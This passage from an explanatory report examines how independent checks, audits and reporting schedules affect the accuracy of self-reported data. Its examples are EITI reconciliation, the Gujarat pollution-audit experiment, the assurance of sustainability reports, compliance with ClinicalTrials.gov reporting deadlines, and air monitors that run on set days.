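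Ravat reports that in the Validations from 2016 to 2018, 57% of countries fell short of satisfactory progress on comprehensive reporting and 71% fell short on data quality. Administrators may be partly to blame, but he also points to groups that lacked the financial expertise to oversee them.

The 2016 Standard's penalties for poor data were mild. To avoid suspension, a country needed satisfactory progress on timely reporting and on the participation of government, companies and civil society. A country with serious weaknesses in data quality and comprehensiveness only had to publish a plan with deadlines for addressing them, though later Validations would take progress on the plan into account. Governments therefore had more reason to publish a poor report on time than to delay it to improve the data.

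### Other checks and other checkers

The 2016 wording of Requirement 4.9 made an independent administrator compulsory unless the EITI board approved an exception. The looser 2023 Standard requires the group to adopt one of the procedures the board has endorsed, and EITI's draft terms of reference from May 2024 set out four. Under the draft, no country has to hire an independent administrator. For example, the group's own secretariat could prepare the report if it has the group's full confidence and others see it as independent.

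| Procedure | What the checker does | What the country needs first |
|---|---|---|
| A | Compares company and government forms, with managers attesting that the figures agree with audited accounts | Audited accounts for all significant payers and agencies |
| B | Makes the same comparison, with auditors certifying the forms | The same, plus companies willing to pay for certification and a national audit office with the power to certify |
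| C | Compares the figures of different government agencies, and any that companies publish elsewhere | Audited accounts, access to agencies' financial systems and confidence in at least some of them |
| D | Assesses where errors are likely, estimates what revenue should be and investigates where the two give cause for concern | A capable secretariat and good information on financial controls and company performance |

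Procedure D is the biggest change. The group first reviews how each agency and company controls its payments, along with what auditors and past corruption cases have revealed. It then estimates a range for expected revenue. For example, if a mine produces 100,000 ounces at $1,300 an ounce and owes a 5% royalty, the expected royalty is $6.5 million, and the group might accept any figure within 10% of that, from $5.85 million to $7.15 million. A reported $5 million would trigger further checks, which could include an ordinary reconciliation of that company's payments.

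This could catch an underpayment even when both sides' records agree, which matching cannot do. But a reported $6 million would pass even though $500,000 is missing. Matching would find that shortfall if only one side had left it out. And if the mine hides part of its production, the expected royalty falls along with the actual one.

The main argument for the change is that it would reduce waste. In countries where years of matching have turned up little except typing errors, the money could pay for work on bigger questions, such as who really owns the companies. Where companies file and pay their taxes online, the payment and receipt records may be the same entry, so comparing them would be pointless. Countries that don't hire an administrator also avoid the procurement that has caused so much delay. Azerbaijan's report for 2014 already included spot checks that auditors chose according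 to risk, and several countries have tried alternatives to full reconciliation since 2020.

Critics worry about independence, because a national secretariat may sit inside a ministry, as Guyana's does, and might then have to question figures from its own superiors. Procedure C would also drop the companies' figures from the comparison for most revenue, as would the simple compilation of government data that Ravat recommends for countries with strong systems. Those figures are needed to expose an official who pockets a payment. Ravat expects some civil-society members to object that they would lose their hands-on oversight of the reconciliation, but he considers this a misreading. He accepts that the EITI could split into countries with the capacity for newer methods and countries that still need an administrator.

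The conditions in the table make such a split likely. The UK could switch to procedure D easily and would lose little, because its differences have been small. Guyana would struggle because its secretariat is short of staff and the production figures it would need for an estimate are in doubt.

Guyana could still apply the principle of concentrating on the largest risks. The oil company Esso and the gold miners AGM and Troy Resources accounted for at least GYD 11.1 billion of the GYD 17.83 billion in the 2018 comparison. With complete forms from these three companies and the two agencies that reported receiving this money, the comparison would have matched more revenue than it did by trying to cover all 59 payers.

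## Whether independent checks make reports more accurate and more trusted

A check can improve a report by finding false figures or by discouraging people from entering them. Ravat's review of EITI reports could not show how much the prospect of a check discourages false reporting. To measure that effect, researchers need to compare similar organisations under strong and weak checks, and measure the true figures separately for both groups. A team of economists did this in India with pollution audits.

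### When a false report pays

Suppose the bakery is tempted to report a salt level that it hasn't reached. Let G be its gain from the false figure, p the chance that somebody checks the figure, d the chance that the check detects the falsehood, and F the bakery's loss if caught. The false report doesn't pay when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

p × d × F ≥ G

Suppose the false figure saves the bakery £10,000 in recipe changes, exposure would cost it £100,000 in lost supermarket orders, and a check detects the falsehood half the time. Then G = 10 and F = 100 (in thousands of pounds), and d = 0.5. The chance of a check must be at least 10/(0.5 × 100) = 0.2, or one report in five.

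A completeness check has a d close to zero for a false answer in a filled field. Even if d were 0.05, because staff occasionally spot an odd figure, p would have to be 2 to deter the bakery, and a probability can't exceed 1. The bakery would therefore still gain by lying even if the intermediary checked every report. With these values of F and G, checking every report deters the bakery only if d is at least 0.1.

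The spot check in the earlier example of forty organisations covered 20 of 285 answers, so p was about 7%. If d is 0.5, exposure has to harm an organisation at least 28.5 times as much as the lie benefits it to deter the lie. Harm on that scale is hard for a voluntary tracker to impose, because it can't fine anyone and relies mainly on embarrassment.

The condition leaves out a lot. Many people tell the truth without a threat, and threats do little to prevent honest mistakes. The bakery also acts on what it believes about p, d and F, so a check it hasn't heard of won't deter it. It can also choose to file nothing.

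Checks are less effective when the bakery hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants to keep the client may overlook the false figure, and then d falls towards zero however skilled the auditor is. Like the bakery, the auditor weighs a gain against a penalty, in this case repeat business against the loss of a licence or reputation.

### Pollution audits that plants paid for

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test a remedy for this conflict of interest (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had had to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

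The rules required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify a firm that filed false reports. But before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants in the study that stayed under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

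### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
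| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Repeat measurements | None during normal operation | A random 20% of readings |

Staff from independent engineering colleges took the repeat measurements, which the study calls backchecks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew that a fifth of readings would get a backcheck, but not which ones.

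Because pollution varies from day to day, a single backcheck can't prove that an auditor lied. The researchers therefore scored each auditor on the average difference between their readings and the backchecks across many readings, letting high readings offset low ones. Random variation tends to cancel out, but a habit of reporting low does not. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

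An auditor with four plants makes twelve visits a year. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance of at least one backcheck in a year would be 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. If a tracker received one report a year from each organisation and checked each report with the same probability, an organisation's chance of being checked that year would be only 20%.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. The results did not affect anyone's pay. About six months after the last audits, a final survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed an audit.

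### False readings fell, and so did pollution

The audits of control plants were badly distorted. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of control plants within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The backchecks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suspect it was cheaper for auditors to report a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

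Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, 29 percentage points more than the roughly 56% that backchecks found. At least a third of the auditors' "compliant" readings must therefore have been false. That share may not hold for the whole region, because the researchers picked control plants for this comparison partly to include auditors who also worked under the new system.

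Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. By the same calculation, at least roughly 8% of the "compliant" readings were still false. Some auditors evidently still misreported readings, since 39% of the particle readings auditors submitted were just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

This result probably did not come only from better auditors joining the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups. When the researchers compared each of these firms with itself, they found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system.

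Plants in the treatment group also polluted less than those in the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the final survey. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extreme readings. It shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were real.

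The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. More truthful audits therefore raised the expected penalty mainly for the worst polluters.

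Actual pollution ended up lower at treatment plants than at control plants, but the audit reports showed it about 0.10 standard deviations higher. Anyone who read only those reports would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the reform. The operator of a tracker that introduces a better check should expect its published results to get worse at first, and would do well to warn readers in advance.

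The new system didn't increase the share of plants that filed audits. About 70% of plants in each group filed in a typical year, although plants could be closed for not filing. The estimated drop in pollution was smaller among plants that filed than among all plants, which suggests that some of the dirtiest control plants had not filed. Stronger checks on filed reports can even discourage filing if the consequences of not filing are milder than those of an honest bad report.

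### Which reform did the work?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each reform separately. The experiment is strong evidence that the package worked in Gujarat, but it can't show that random assignment, central payment or backchecks would have worked alone. There are reasons to think each would have been weak without the others. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. Backchecks would be less effective if plants could still seek out auditors known for leniency. An auditor assigned at random would still have to skip measurements that the fee didn't cover.

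The evidence on the separate parts is weaker. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump at control plants. The researchers attribute this to the bonuses, but they did not randomise the timing, so anything else that changed for the treatment group at the turn of the year could also explain it.

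The bonuses seem too small to fully explain why auditors changed their behavior. The researchers estimate that taking readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, but the difference between the top and bottom rates of pay was only 17,500. Counting only that year's audits, an auditor would still have made more money by cheating. Auditors may have feared losing their certificates or their places in the scheme, or they may have been willing to do honest work once the fee covered its cost.

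Backchecks may by themselves have made auditors' reports more accurate. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently had a backcheck reported more accurately at control plants, where they previously had no reason to expect one. Their accuracy didn't change at treatment plants, where they already expected backchecks. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it fits the idea that auditors respond to how likely they think a check is.

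Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2003 study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. In the deterrence condition, higher pay raises F because the official has more to lose, but the expected loss is still zero if p is zero.

The package cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment. The researchers estimated the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they stress that both figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

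Most trackers would find the Gujarat model hard to copy. The regulator could require a plant to accept an auditor it hadn't chosen, while a voluntary tracker would have to persuade its members. Someone would also have to fund the central pool that pays the auditors. Changing who selects and pays the checker removes a reason to hide falsehoods, but many promises, unlike chimney emissions, leave nothing for a second team to measure.

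### Do readers trust assured reports more?

The regulator in Gujarat had learned from years of experience with the audits to discount them. Most readers of a published report have no such experience and must judge it by its contents and what the checker says about it. Accounting researchers have studied how readers judge sustainability reports, in which companies describe their environmental and social performance.

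*Assurance of sustainability reports* (Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart, 2009) describes an early questionnaire experiment with report users. The experiment varied whether the report had assurance, whether the assurance was limited or reasonable, and whether it came from an accountant or a specialist consultant. Assurance made the information seem more reliable. On average, neither the level of assurance nor the type of provider made a significant difference. But readers had more confidence in reasonable assurance when it came from a top-tier accounting firm than from a consultant, a difference that did not appear with limited assurance.

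That result is worrying, because a company could buy the cheaper check and get much of the same credit. Later work is more reassuring about whether readers can tell the levels apart. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 117 MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, and 110 experienced auditors. All of them read about a fictional electronics company that had beaten its target for reducing water use, and then read an auditor's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance. The limited version explained that the work was "substantially less in scope" and that the auditor expressed no opinion. Participants rated from 1 to 11 how confident they were that the water disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

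| Level of assurance | Investors' confidence | Auditors' confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 7.38 | 7.52 | −0.14 |
| Limited | 6.49 | 5.80 | +0.69 |

The investors did distinguish between the levels, but they lowered their confidence by only 0.89 points for limited assurance, about half as much as the auditors did. The two groups largely agreed about reasonable assurance. The experiment also varied whether the company wrote its report for investors alone or for a wider public, but this made no significant difference to confidence.

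Under limited assurance, investors rated accuracy at about 6.8 on average, while auditors rated it at 5.9. Their average ratings for completeness were much closer, at 5.9 and 5.7. The investors' excess confidence thus seems to be more about whether the figures are right than whether any are missing. This is only suggestive, because it relies on the published averages and the researchers didn't test the comparison.

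The main result isn't very firm either. The researchers had predicted a larger gap for limited assurance and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.042. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The auditors' ratings are also only a benchmark, because the disclosure was fictional and had no real water data behind it, so the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. Since every participant saw some form of assurance, it also can't show how much confidence assurance adds compared with none.

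The experiment probably overstates how much attention readers pay to the level of assurance. Participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and those who got them wrong received feedback and tried again. Few people read the auditor's statement at the back of a company report that carefully.

How assurance is presented can matter as much as its level. *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* describes an experiment in which nonprofessional investors read reports that combined financial and sustainability information. The level of assurance on the sustainability information affected their investment judgements only when it appeared in a separate assurance report, where *limited* assurance unexpectedly produced the more favourable judgements. This doesn't contradict the finding that people trust reasonable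 assurance more, because willingness to invest isn't the same as trust in a figure. But the result suggests that a company may have little to gain from paying for the stronger check.

### How trust can rise more than accuracy

Suppose that 60% of the claims in a report are true, and that readers estimate this correctly. The company then hires a reviewer, whose light check raises the true share to 62%. Readers see the reviewer's name and raise their estimate to 75%. The report is slightly more accurate, but readers now overestimate its accuracy by 13 percentage points.

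These numbers are invented, and no study discussed here measured both the accuracy of reports and readers' trust in those same reports. The experiments on trust used made-up companies or didn't test the accuracy of the claims, while the Gujarat experiment measured accuracy but not what the public believed. Journal of Accountancy's *Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality* (2019) noted that little was known about whether assurance improves sustainability reports at all. We therefore don't know how often readers trust reports more than their accuracy justifies, though we can describe how that could happen.

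In the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, readers were overconfident, by the auditors' standard, when reports had limited assurance, which is the level most companies buy. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD, 2025) found that 83% of the company reports it reviewed had limited assurance, 16% had a mixture of limited and reasonable assurance, and only 1% had reasonable assurance throughout.

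Martinez et al. distinguish two accounts in the research literature of why companies buy assurance. In one, a company uses assurance to signal that its information is good, which benefits readers. In the other, it uses assurance strategically to convince people that it behaves as they expect. A company with the second motive has an incentive to choose the check that adds the most credibility for the least scrutiny, which will be a light check by a well-known firm if readers respond mainly to the firm's presence.

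Readers may also trust items that nobody checked because other items in the same report were checked. An accountant might check the bakery's claims about energy use but not about salt, yet a badge on the cover makes it look as if both were checked. This is harder to avoid when one report mixes levels of assurance. Accountants sometimes give reasonable assurance on some of a company's disclosures and limited assurance on others, as Sheldon (2016) points out in *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*. A reader who remembers only that the report "had reasonable assurance" will put too much trust in the figures that had limited assurance.

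### Wording and labels

The obvious remedy is a clearer disclaimer. The disclaimer in the 2025 experiment seems to have lowered investors' confidence somewhat, but not to the auditors' level. The investors knew the check was weaker, but perhaps not how much weaker.

Research on financial audits points to the same difficulty. In their review of earlier work, Bhaskar and colleagues report that investors and auditors came to agree on what the standard phrases in an audit report meant, but still disagreed about how much work an auditor should do before using them. Readers can tell from a label such as "limited" that one check ranks below another, but not what work was done in either.

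Describing the work itself may help. The IAASB's model reports for limited assurance include a section summarising that work. Because the details depend on the engagement, the models show only where the section goes and roughly what it contains, so a practitioner can still fill it with generalities.

Labeling each item as checked or unchecked can keep readers from extending their trust to unchecked figures. CFA Institute (2024), an association of investment professionals, gives the example of Coca-Cola, whose 2022 assurance statements had appendices listing the indicators covered and the criteria for judging them. Some of the criteria came from the company's own manuals, and CFA Institute encourages investors to look up the criteria and decide whether they seem reasonable. An appendix helps only the people who open it, but a tracker could put the same information beside each answer.

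For the bakery's reported 1.02 grams of salt, the difference might look like this:

| Short label | Fuller label |
|---|---|
| Verified | The bakery answered every question. Nobody compared this figure with outside evidence. |
| Independently reviewed | An accountant whom the bakery chose and paid compared 5 of the 50 loaves with laboratory certificates and found one difference. |
| Spot-checked | The tracker's staff bought 10 of the 50 loaves without notice and had them tested. Their average was 1.11 grams. |

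The fuller labels show how much somebody checked, whether the method could have exposed a false figure, and whether the checker had a reason to ignore one. This is much of what readers need to apply the deterrence condition themselves. The fuller labels also include what the check found, which a one-word label leaves out.

Some readers will skip longer labels and remember only that a check took place. In the 2025 experiment the gap disappeared when the company had bought the stronger check, so a more thorough check may help more than better wording, though it is more expensive. None of these experiments tested labels on a progress tracker, but an operator could do so cheaply by showing one group of visitors the word "verified" and another the sentence "Nobody compared this figure with outside evidence", then asking both how likely it is that the bread contains 1.02 grams of salt.

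## How reporting schedules change what is reported

The auditors in Gujarat knew that somebody would repeat a fifth of their readings, but not which ones, whereas most trackers tell implementers well in advance when the next report is due. The schedule determines how old the information is when somebody reads it, and can change how implementers behave around the dates when they expect scrutiny.

### How old the data is

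Suppose a tracker takes a snapshot every T months and publishes it after a lag of L months. On publication day, the newest data is L months old. It keeps ageing until the next snapshot comes out T months later, and by then it is L + T months old. A reader who arrives at a random time will on average be halfway between these points:

Average age = L + T/2

Maximum age = L + T

| Schedule | Average age | Maximum age |
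|---|---|---|
| Annual, 4-month lag | 10 months | 16 months |
| Annual, 1-month lag | 7 months | 13 months |
| Twice a year, 4-month lag | 7 months | 10 months |
| Quarterly, 1-month lag | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| Every two years, 10-month lag | 22 months | 34 months |

The last row roughly matches the nutrition tracker's recent pace. The second and third rows have the same average age, but the second needs only half as many reports. Cutting the lag by a month makes the data a month fresher on average, while cutting the interval between reports by a month makes it only half a month fresher. An operator with a long lag should therefore usually shorten it before asking for more reports. With the two-year delays common at the EITI, moving from annual to twice-yearly reports would have lowered the average age by just three months.

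The formula counts from the date of the snapshot. If a ministry fills in its form with a stunting rate from a survey two years earlier, the rate is two years older than the formula's result. Annual payment totals also reflect older information, because the average payment was made six months before the year ended. With a 4-month lag, a reader of these totals sees payments that are on average 16 months old, not 10.

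### Trial results and their review

On ClinicalTrials.gov, the US National Library of Medicine's public register of medical studies, the deadline for reporting results depends on when a trial is completed. A 2007 law, clarified by a rule that took effect in 2017, requires sponsors, which include drug companies, universities and hospitals, to submit the results of certain trials within a year of completion. The requirement covers trials that have a link to the United States and test a product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but not the earliest stage of drug testing or small feasibility studies of devices.

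The National Library of Medicine's *Posting Summary Results within 30 days* describes the two parts of the review. Before submission, software flags errors such as missing information. Afterwards, staff read the record and look for apparent errors, deficiencies and inconsistencies. They send the sponsor "major" comments, which it must address, and "advisory" ones, which it may ignore. A record might get a major comment if it lists more patients analysed than enrolled, or gives a number of patients for an outcome defined as a length of time. These are completeness and consistency checks, so they miss a false figure that the sponsor repeats throughout the record.

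Correcting a record can take several exchanges, and the public used to have to wait until these were finished to see the results. Since January 2020, the National Library of Medicine has been able to post results within 30 days of submission, even if the review is incomplete, for records that meet set criteria (*Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures*, 2020). A record with unresolved major comments is posted with a prominent note and brief comments showing where the apparent problems are, while advisory comments stay private. The sponsor can't fix these problems before posting (National Library of Medicine, 2020).

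Posting the mistakes found in a record is more useful to readers than the nutrition tracker's "pending" label, which shows only that a check is under way. It also gives sponsors a reason to submit a clean record, since their mistakes will be public within a month. But posting doesn't force sponsors to finish the corrections. When the FDA sent reminders in 2026, it included sponsors that might not have completed the library's review.

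If every sponsor met the deadline, results would appear within about 13 months of a trial's end, 12 for the sponsor and one for the library.

### Missed deadlines

Most trials missed the deadline. For *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the register every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and looked for results from each trial required to report them. Of 4,209 such trials, 1,722 (41%) had reported on time. About a third had reported nothing, as Julie Steenhuysen wrote for Reuters, so roughly a quarter had reported late. The same data could support the headline "two-thirds reported" or "most missed the deadline". The on-time share had not changed since July 2018.

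Universities, hospitals and governments were far more likely to break the reporting rule than companies, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to be on time, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail* (2020). Companies have the most obvious financial motive to hide a failed drug, so concealment probably doesn't explain most of the missing results. The campaign group TranspariMED thinks academics gain little in their careers from writing up a treatment that didn't work.

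Anyone can repeat this kind of check without the sponsors' cooperation because the register contains both the date from which the deadline is counted and the date of submission. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker from the University of Oxford, does so every week. It lists individual trials with their sponsors and the number of days each is overdue, ranks the sponsors, and estimates the fines that the US government could have imposed. A reader learns within about a week that a report is overdue. Frequent updates can't speed up the reports, however, so the results may still be more than a year old when they arrive.

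Newer figures are hard to compare with the 2020 study. An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to fall under the law. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) cites a figure of 21.5% from an independent tracking tool. TranspariMED blames the way the law is written, because the FDA has to check each trial's files to establish whether the law applies. The FDA did not disclose which period its figure covers, as the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out. Neither figure shows that reporting has improved since 2019, when a third of results were missing. If a count includes older trials, late sponsors have had more years to report, so the missing share can be lower even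 if no sponsor has become more punctual.

### A fine that nobody has paid

Sponsors that break the rule risk a fine of $10,000 a day. The FDA starts with a "pre-notice" that invites the sponsor to correct the problem. It may then send a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to act before a fine becomes possible. The FDA sent 232 pre-notices between 2013 and spring 2026, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026). In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of enforcement actions listed eight formal notices and no fines. These totals don't show whether most sponsors complied after the pre-notice or the FDA did not pursue them.

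The deterrence condition from the pollution audits was p × d × F ≥ G. Here, d is close to 1 for any trial that the law clearly covers, because a missing report is easy to detect. The law allows a large fine, F, but no late sponsor has so far paid one, so only embarrassment and the trouble of dealing with the regulator are left to deter late reporting. DeVito and colleagues thought that poor compliance probably reflected the lack of enforcement.

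Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to impose fines. The agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to make pre-notices public, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In March 2026, the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects hundreds of missing results to appear because similar reminders from European regulators have worked. His group had proposed the idea to the FDA, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. DeVito also welcomed the emails and said they might scare enough sponsors into reporting, according to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*. Christopher Morten of New York University, who led the petition, feared that the effort would be mostly symbolic.

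A test of these predictions would compare the trials named in the emails with similar trials whose sponsors received no email. TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients and count how many have since reported. That count will be useful, but it will include some who would have reported anyway.

The FDA has also continued to write to individual companies. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that Duchesnay and Addex received letters in October. In a letter to Duchesnay about a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents, the FDA mentions only "potential noncompliance" and asks the company to check its records. This is the wording of a pre-notice, which is a much weaker finding than the headline suggests.

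### Air monitors that ran every sixth day

Readers can at least see when a report is late. A schedule can do more harm when implementers report on time but behave differently on the days the report covers than on other days.

Under the US Clean Air Act, some air pollution monitors take a reading only once every six days, on dates that the government publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare the air in the same places on monitored and unmonitored days. Satellites can estimate the haze of fine particles whether or not the monitor on the ground is running.

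The air was worse on unmonitored days, and the difference was statistically significant, though not necessarily large. Weekly habits such as commuting can't easily explain it, because a monitor that runs every sixth day runs once on each day of the week every 42 days. Weather has no obvious reason to follow a six-day cycle either.

Zou attributes the gap to polluters that briefly cut emissions on monitored days, especially when pollution is high and a city is most at risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that the places with the largest gaps tended to have high particle levels and monitoring every six days. The gaps were also closely associated with wood product manufacturing and mining. These patterns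 fit deliberate timing better than an accident of measurement, although satellite data can't show which polluters cut emissions or why.

A made-up town shows how accurate readings can mislead. Suppose that its pollution is 10 units on monitored days and 12 on all others. The monitor's average is 10, but the true average is

(10 + 5 × 12)/6 ≈ 11.7

If the limit is 11, the town passes when it should fail. An inspector who tested the monitor would find it in perfect order.

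### Skipped readings

The polluters in Zou's study changed the air while the monitor was running, but a monitor's operator can also switch it off. In the United States, local governments run many of the monitors used to assess their own air quality. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for signs that these governments skip readings when they expect bad air. Counties issue public alerts based on their own pollution forecasts, so the researchers tested whether monitors stopped more often on alert days. They began with a Jersey City monitor that was suspected to have been shut down deliberately during a 2013 traffic jam, and found that its sampling rate was 33% lower on alert days.

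They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. These are a minority, and the method detects only shutdowns that coincide with alerts, but the result still shows that gaps in a self-report may not be random. If a monitor misses the 5% of readings when pollution is highest, its item completeness is 95% but its average is too low.

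The US Acid Rain Program limits emissions from power plants. If a plant supplies too few readings, the regulator fills the gap with the highest value from the recent past, so the plant gains nothing by skipping a bad reading. Zou, who explained this rule on a podcast by the research institute Resources for the Future, says that plants supply very nearly all their data. The rule may not be the only reason, since the programme differs from city air monitoring in other ways.

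A tracker could borrow the idea by assuming the worst when a report is missing. If the bakery skipped a report, the site could show its salt level as 1.2 grams, the starting figure, and note that this is an assumption. This approach would have cut the nutrition tracker's headline figure from 63% to 24%. That would be harsh on understaffed ministries that are doing well, and a voluntary tracker might lose members over it, so showing both figures seems fairer.

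### What carries over to self-reports

The air studies concern machines that measure something physical, whereas trackers mostly collect written answers. Their lesson about timing applies best to questions about a single date or short period. A bakery that must report the salt in the bread it sells in December can truthfully report a lower figure by using less salt that month. A company asked how many complaints are open on 31 December can do the same by closing a batch on the 30th.

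Questions about a whole year are harder to game in this way because they cover every day. Some conduct is also hard to change for only a short time. A factory can burn less fuel for a day, but a ministry can't train 5,000 nurses in one. Zou's results therefore give little reason to suspect timing games with commitments that are slow and expensive to carry out.

Self-reports are easier to game than the six-day monitors were. A polluter that wanted a good reading had to make the air cleaner for a day, while an implementer that writes its own answer can choose flattering words without changing its conduct. Changing the schedule does little about this unless somebody also compares the answer with outside evidence.

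### Calendar, event-triggered and unannounced checks

| Timing | What it does well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Everyone can see who is late, and reports are comparable | Implementers can prepare for the date, and changes just after it stay hidden until the next report |
| Event-triggered | Important news arrives sooner | Readers can't tell "nothing happened" from "nobody reported it" |
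| Unannounced | Implementers can't prepare for a particular day | It needs a right of access or evidence that outsiders can collect |

Event-triggered reporting depends on how clearly the rules define the event. "Completion of the trial" is a fairly good trigger because the register shows the date, though the sponsor enters that date itself. Even so, estimates of the share of missing results from the FDA and an independent tool differ by eight percentage points. A trigger such as "any material change in safety practice" would be much worse, because the implementer would decide what was material, and outsiders would not know it had made a decision. A yearly confirmation that nothing else happened helps, because an implementer that left out an event would then be making a false statement instead of just staying silent.

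Making checks unannounced can deter misconduct without adding more checks. On the six-day schedule, the monitor is off for five days out of six, and no penalty can deter a polluter on a day with no chance of detection. If the monitor instead had a one-in-six chance of running each day, it would take about as many readings in a year, but polluters would risk detection every day. Suppose for simplicity that each dirty day is a separate offence and that a running monitor always detects it. The polluter then loses on average by cheating if the penalty is more than six times the gain. Random monitoring would also give a fair estimate of average pollution, because polluters couldn't arrange to be clean on the monitored days.

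A tracker's staff can buy bread without notice, but they can't inspect a ministry unannounced. They could get part of the benefit of a surprise check by choosing which period to check after it has passed. In January, they might ask the bakery for its salt results from the week of 17 August, which it had no reason to prepare for. This prevents the bakery from preparing for a known reporting date, but it could still invent the results.

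### The price of fresher data

Moving from annual reports with a 4-month lag to quarterly ones with a 1-month lag makes the data 7.5 months fresher on average. If 40 organisations spend 30 hours on each report, their total rises from 1,200 hours a year to 4,800. If the intermediary has 800 hours a year for checking, it can spend 20 hours on each annual report but only 5 on each quarterly one. The shorter check may find fewer false answers, which would lower d.

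The intermediary could instead choose a quarter of the quarterly reports at random and spend the full 20 hours on each. If each report has an independent 25% chance of selection, an organisation has about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of at least one thorough check in a year, compared with 100% under annual reporting. Some scrutiny is still lost, but no organisation would know which of its reports would be checked thoroughly.

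Whether the extra reports are worth it depends on how quickly the facts change. If changes come at random and a fact lasts m months on average, the chance that an answer of age a is out of date is

1 − e^(−a/m)

| How often the fact changes on average | Chance that a 10-month-old answer is out of date | Chance that a 2.5-month-old answer is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 96% | 57% |
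| Every 2 years | 34% | 10% |
| Every 10 years | 8% | 2% |

An annual cycle, such as the OECD's for AI companies, is enough for facts in the bottom row. Quarterly reports help a lot with facts in the middle row. For facts in the top row, even quarterly reports are out of date more often than not, so it would be better to require a report whenever the fact changes.

Asking every question every quarter also encourages superficial updates. If a policy changes once in ten years, the organisation will paste in last quarter's answer, perhaps with a few words changed to make it look new, and the answer will pass a completeness check. Reports can also be more frequent than measurements. The nutrition tracker let organisations without a new survey submit a best estimate, and a quarterly form would have collected many more of these estimates. An operator can avoid some of this by letting organisations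 mark an answer "unchanged" and by showing the date a figure was last measured as well as the date it was last reported.

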